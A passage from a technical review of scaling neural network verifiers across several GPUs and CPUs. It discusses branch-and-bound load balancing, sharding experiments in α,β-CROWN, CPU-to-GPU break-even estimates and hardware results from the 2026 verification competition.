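where W is the number of subproblems and D is the number of nodes on the longest path. The table uses B = 1,024 and a longest path of 30 nodes. For the small tree, which consists of the eight subtrees from the earlier example, it gives the time for exactly 30 rounds.

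| Tree | One GPU | Two GPUs | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 subproblems | 0.65 s | 0.63 s | 0.61 s |
| 500,000 subproblems | 35.4 s | 18.0 s | 4.9 s |

Eight GPUs search the small tree only 7% faster than one, because every round still includes a fixed 20 milliseconds. On the large tree, eight GPUs are about seven times as fast as one.

Measured results on other problems are lower than this ideal. Helbecque and colleagues report that, on flow-shop scheduling problems, an earlier single-machine version of their program reached an average efficiency of 63% on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and 75% on eight AMD MI50s, or speedups of about five and six. They then added work stealing between machines and tested the new version on up to 1,024 GPUs.

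No published neural network verifier appears to divide its search tree across GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin mention that this "has been studied", but they name no example, and they list a version based on input splits as future work.

### Flow-shop scheduling on a GPU supercomputer

The strongest evidence that many GPUs can share one tree comes from Gmys, who ran a parallel branch-and-bound program for the flow-shop problem on up to 384 V100 GPUs. In this problem, every job passes through a series of machines in the same sequence, and the aim is to find the job order that finishes earliest. The program solved 11 of the 23 standard benchmark problems that had remained open since 1993.

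The largest solved problem had a tree of 339 trillion nodes and took 13 hours on 256 GPUs. Gmys estimates that the same computation would take 64 years of CPU time, so each GPU did the work of about 165 CPU cores. Efficiency was about 90% in three scaling tests.

| Time on one GPU | Number of GPUs | Time at 90% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 | about 4 minutes |
| 4 hours | 64 | about 4 minutes |
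| 27 hours | 128 | about 14 minutes |

In each test, every GPU had at least four minutes of work. If verification scaled equally well, a query that takes one GPU an hour could use 16 GPUs efficiently, but these tests give no reason to expect that a one-minute query could.

Gmys also balances the load at two levels. The program numbers all possible job orders, so each piece of work is an interval of numbers. On each GPU, thousands of small searches run in parallel, each exploring its own interval. When fewer than 80% of them are active, the GPU pauses the search and redistributes work. An idle search takes the right half of another's interval if that interval is longer than average and covers more than 40,320 job orders. The 80% threshold keeps balancing from interrupting the search too often, and the minimum length prevents steals too small to be worthwhile.

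Between machines, a coordinator keeps a copy of every worker's intervals. Workers report their remaining intervals from time to time, and the coordinator compares each report with its copy. When a worker runs out of work, the coordinator gives it part of another worker's intervals. The victim isn't interrupted and receives the change only at its next report. It may explore some of the stolen work in the meantime, which wastes time but doesn't affect correctness.

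A verifier could use the same scheme with lists of splits instead of intervals. If a machine crashed, the coordinator would still have copies of its subproblems. The program's coordinator regularly saves all the copies to disk, so a long run can restart after a failure or when its reserved time on the supercomputer runs out.

The interval numbering doesn't carry over to ReLU splits, because it relies on every possible job order being known before the search starts, and a verifier normally chooses the next neuron to split from the bounds it has just computed. A verifier whose subproblems all go through the same matrix products also doesn't need work stealing inside the GPU.

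The biggest difference is the amount of work to divide. Bounding a flow-shop node takes less than a microsecond, and each GPU processed about 28 million nodes per second in the largest run. β-CROWN processed about 1,760 branches per second on the small classifier Base. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with BaBSR, β-CROWN averaged about 510,000 branches per query. If 256 GPUs shared those branches, each would get about 2,000, enough for two full batches. Hundreds of GPUs would therefore make sense only for far larger queries.

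Gmys also uses the CPU cores to search for a better incumbent while the GPUs explore the tree. In a yes-or-no verification query, CPU cores could similarly search for counterexamples, but this would not help if the property holds.

### One network divided among several GPUs

Dividing a network, usually called sharding, addresses a shortage of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added two forms of sharding to α,β-CROWN in June 2026 and tested both on two GPUs.

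With tensor parallelism, the GPUs divide the weights and the calculations. For a pair of layers, each of the two GPUs computes half of the first layer's outputs and applies its part of the second layer's weights to them. The GPUs then add their results together. This almost halves peak memory on the earlier network with one very wide layer.

In deeper networks, the verifier also needs bounds on the neurons between the divided layers, because the relaxation of each ReLU depends on them. Computing these bounds accurately would require communication at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use interval arithmetic instead, which can allow combinations of neuron values that no input produces, as in the two-input example at the start.

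The bounds therefore become much looser as networks get deeper. On three digit classifiers from the verification competition, the lower bounds differed from the single-GPU bounds by at most 0.00000006 on the shallowest network, 5.64 on a deeper one and 792 on the deepest. The looser bounds are still valid, but a margin bound hundreds of units too low is of little use for closing subproblems. A verifier would need many more splits to compensate, and might not finish.

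Fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU gathers a layer's full weights just before using them, avoids this problem. The arithmetic is the same as on one GPU, and the bounds were identical to the last bit in all eight tests.

The memory saving depends on how much of the memory the weights take up. The table gives peak memory in megabytes. The first three rows are for a single bounding call and the last two are for ten rounds of branch-and-bound.

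| Network and task | One GPU | Each of two GPUs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 neurons | 3,800 | 2,527 | −34% |
| 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | 14,759 | 9,782 | −34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | 16,726 | 10,232 | −39% |
| Digit classifier, batch size 512 | 211.7 | 215.7 | +2% |
| Digit classifier, batch size 4,096 | 1,537.3 | 1,541.4 | +0.3% |

The digit classifier has only 1.5 MB of weights. Nearly all of its memory goes to the adjustable slopes for its ReLUs, which take about 1.5 GB because every subproblem in the batch has its own set. Dividing the weights among the GPUs saves less memory than the extra 4 MB the GPUs need to exchange them.

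This result concerns memory, and the experiment doesn't split the search tree across GPUs. Both versions processed the same 49,888 subproblems with the larger batch size, and the unchanged memory per GPU suggests that each GPU bounded the whole batch, so that the second repeated the first one's work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report no running times for either form of sharding.

Dividing the tree between the two GPUs would also divide the slopes. Based on the two batch sizes in the table, each extra subproblem in a batch takes about 0.37 MB. If each GPU took 2,048 of the 4,096 subproblems, it would need about 780 MB, roughly half as much as with sharded weights, and the GPUs would also share the bounding work.

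However, dividing the tree can't help if one subproblem is too large for a GPU. On a large residual network, the verifier proved the property without any splits, but the slopes still took more than 4 GB, compared with about 95 MB for the weights. For a network several times this size, the GPUs would have to divide the slopes of a single subproblem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call this the main task for future work.

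### How many CPU cores match one GPU

CPU verifiers often use slower, tighter bounds and need fewer subproblems. A comparison with a GPU therefore has to account for the size of each tree as well as the speed of each processor. A GPU takes

(GPU tree size) / (GPU rate)

seconds, where the rate is the number of subproblems it bounds per second. If n cores each have a certain rate on their own and work together at a certain efficiency, they take

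(CPU tree size) / (n × core rate × efficiency)

seconds. Setting the two times equal gives the break-even number of cores:

cores needed = (GPU rate / core rate) × (CPU tree size / GPU tree size) / efficiency.

In the cost model, a GPU running full batches of 1,024 bounds 14,400 subproblems per second. If a CPU core bounds 20 per second, the GPU is 720 times as fast as one core. If tighter bounds make the CPU's tree one-tenth the size of the GPU's and the cores work at 50% efficiency, matching the GPU takes 720 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 144 cores.

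Those inputs are made up. The other rows of the table use the measurements that Wang and colleagues published for β-CROWN and BaBSR, but still assume an efficiency of 50%.

| Comparison | GPU rate / core rate | CPU tree / GPU tree | Cores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 720 | 1/10 | 144 |
| β-CROWN on both, Base network | 55 | 1 | 110 |
| β-CROWN on both, Wide network | 97 | 1 | 194 |
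| β-CROWN on both, Deep network | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| BaBSR on a CPU, β-CROWN on a GPU | 5,300 | 1/500 | 21 |

When the same program runs on both CPUs and GPUs, one GPU matches between 16 and almost 200 CPU cores. The number is low for Deep because its trees are small and might not keep even 16 cores busy.

In the last row, a GPU that is thousands of times as fast per subproblem loses most of its advantage because its tree is 500 times as large. The estimate of 21 cores is very uncertain. Both verifiers timed out on some queries, BaBSR far more often, so both averages understate the tree sizes, and 21 cores is probably too few. However, Lu and Kumar's results for BaBSR on Base suggest roughly one branch per second per core, more than twice the rate used in the table, which would lower the estimate to about nine cores.

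The number of CPU cores needed to match the GPU also depends on parallel efficiency. β-CROWN's batched program ran at 9% efficiency on 16 cores, and at that rate it would need about 600 cores to match the GPU on Base. At the 79% efficiency that nnenum achieved on six cores, it would need about 70. Efficiency usually falls as cores are added, and the returns in the thousand-worker cloud run began to level off at just over a hundred workers.

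For some queries, no number of cores is enough to match β-CROWN's speed. More cores can't shorten the time needed for the longest path in the tree unless they also speed up each bounding call. Lu and Kumar report that BaBSR averaged 4,016 seconds and 417 branches on Deep, which implies nearly ten seconds per branch on one core. This is probably an overestimate, because the branch count leaves out queries that some of the tested methods couldn't solve. But even at three seconds per branch, the cores could process at most two levels of the tree in the 5.7 seconds that β-CROWN averaged for a whole query on Deep.

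The best balance between fast bounds and small trees varies by problem. One flow-shop problem took about 600 CPU-hours with the simple bound that Gmys uses. An earlier program with a tighter bound needed 22 years of CPU time, about 300 times as much. Gmys describes the opposite development for the quadratic assignment problem, the problem of placing facilities to minimize the total cost of moving goods between them. In 2002, researchers solved a well-known instance in seven days with about 650 processors and 12 billion nodes. In 2019, others solved it in four days on a GPU cluster with a much tighter bound and only about a million nodes.

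Verifiers seem to need something in between, since the fastest bounds performed worse than BaBSR in Xu and colleagues' tests, even with GPU batches. The CPU-to-GPU tree ratio in the formula therefore has to be measured with the bounding methods being compared.

### Hardware in the 2026 competition

The verification competition allows a comparison at equal cost, because each team chooses one of three rented machines with the same price. Ladner and colleagues report the following choices for 2026, where a vCPU is usually one of the two threads that a physical core can run.

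| Machine | Memory | Tools | Final places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 vCPUs, no GPU | 256 GB | 3 | 9, 11, 12 |
| 32 vCPUs and an A10G GPU | 128 GB | 10 | 1 to 8, 10, 13 |
| 8 vCPUs and a V100 GPU | 61 GB | 0 | – |

At the rates in the made-up example, 64 vCPUs at 50% efficiency would match the GPU only if the CPU's tree were at most 4.4% the size of the GPU's, even assuming each vCPU were as fast as a full core. The GPU machine would also have 32 vCPUs of its own.

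In the main track, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 2,279. PyRAT was third with 1,814. SuperSimple was the best tool on the CPU machine, with 665. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the most successful tools combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch-and-bound.

It is unclear from the results how much of this lead comes from the hardware, because the tools also use different algorithms. NNV came fifth on the GPU machine but uses the GPU only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees. Its other methods run entirely on the CPU. On the CPU machine, SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property with one set of bounds, without branching. SobolBox looks for counterexamples by sampling, and its claims that a property holds aren't proofs. Of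 the three tools on that machine, only nnenum runs a complete parallel search.

Scores also depend on how many kinds of network a tool supports. Each benchmark is worth up to 100 points, and nnenum entered 13 while α,β-CROWN entered 24. Bugs can affect scores even more. Agate used a GPU but finished last with no points, partly because an error in its output made its counterexamples invalid.

Many of the queries need no tree search. SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 46%, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. The queries that α,β-CROWN solved and that do need a tree search may still finish well within the time limit. The competition gives no extra points for speed, so spreading the tree over twice as much hardware would gain points only on queries that otherwise time out.

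PyRAT's results from 2025 and 2026 come closest to a comparison of machines, but they are weak evidence of the GPU's value because more than the machine changed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT ranked third on the CPU machine, ahead of two tools on the GPU machine. In 2026 PyRAT moved to the GPU machine and came third again, but the number of ranked tools had risen from seven to 13, the main track had grown from 16 benchmarks to 24, and PyRAT itself had changed.

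None of the available machines had more than one GPU, and no team could use several machines for a query, so the competition provides no evidence on multi-GPU or distributed search. A direct test would run the same verifier on one, two, four and eight GPUs, with the same bounding method and splitting rule, on properties that hold and take one GPU at least several minutes to verify. Both the running time and the number of subproblems would be recorded, because the subproblem counts would help distinguish speedup lost to poor load balancing from speedup lost to a larger search tree.
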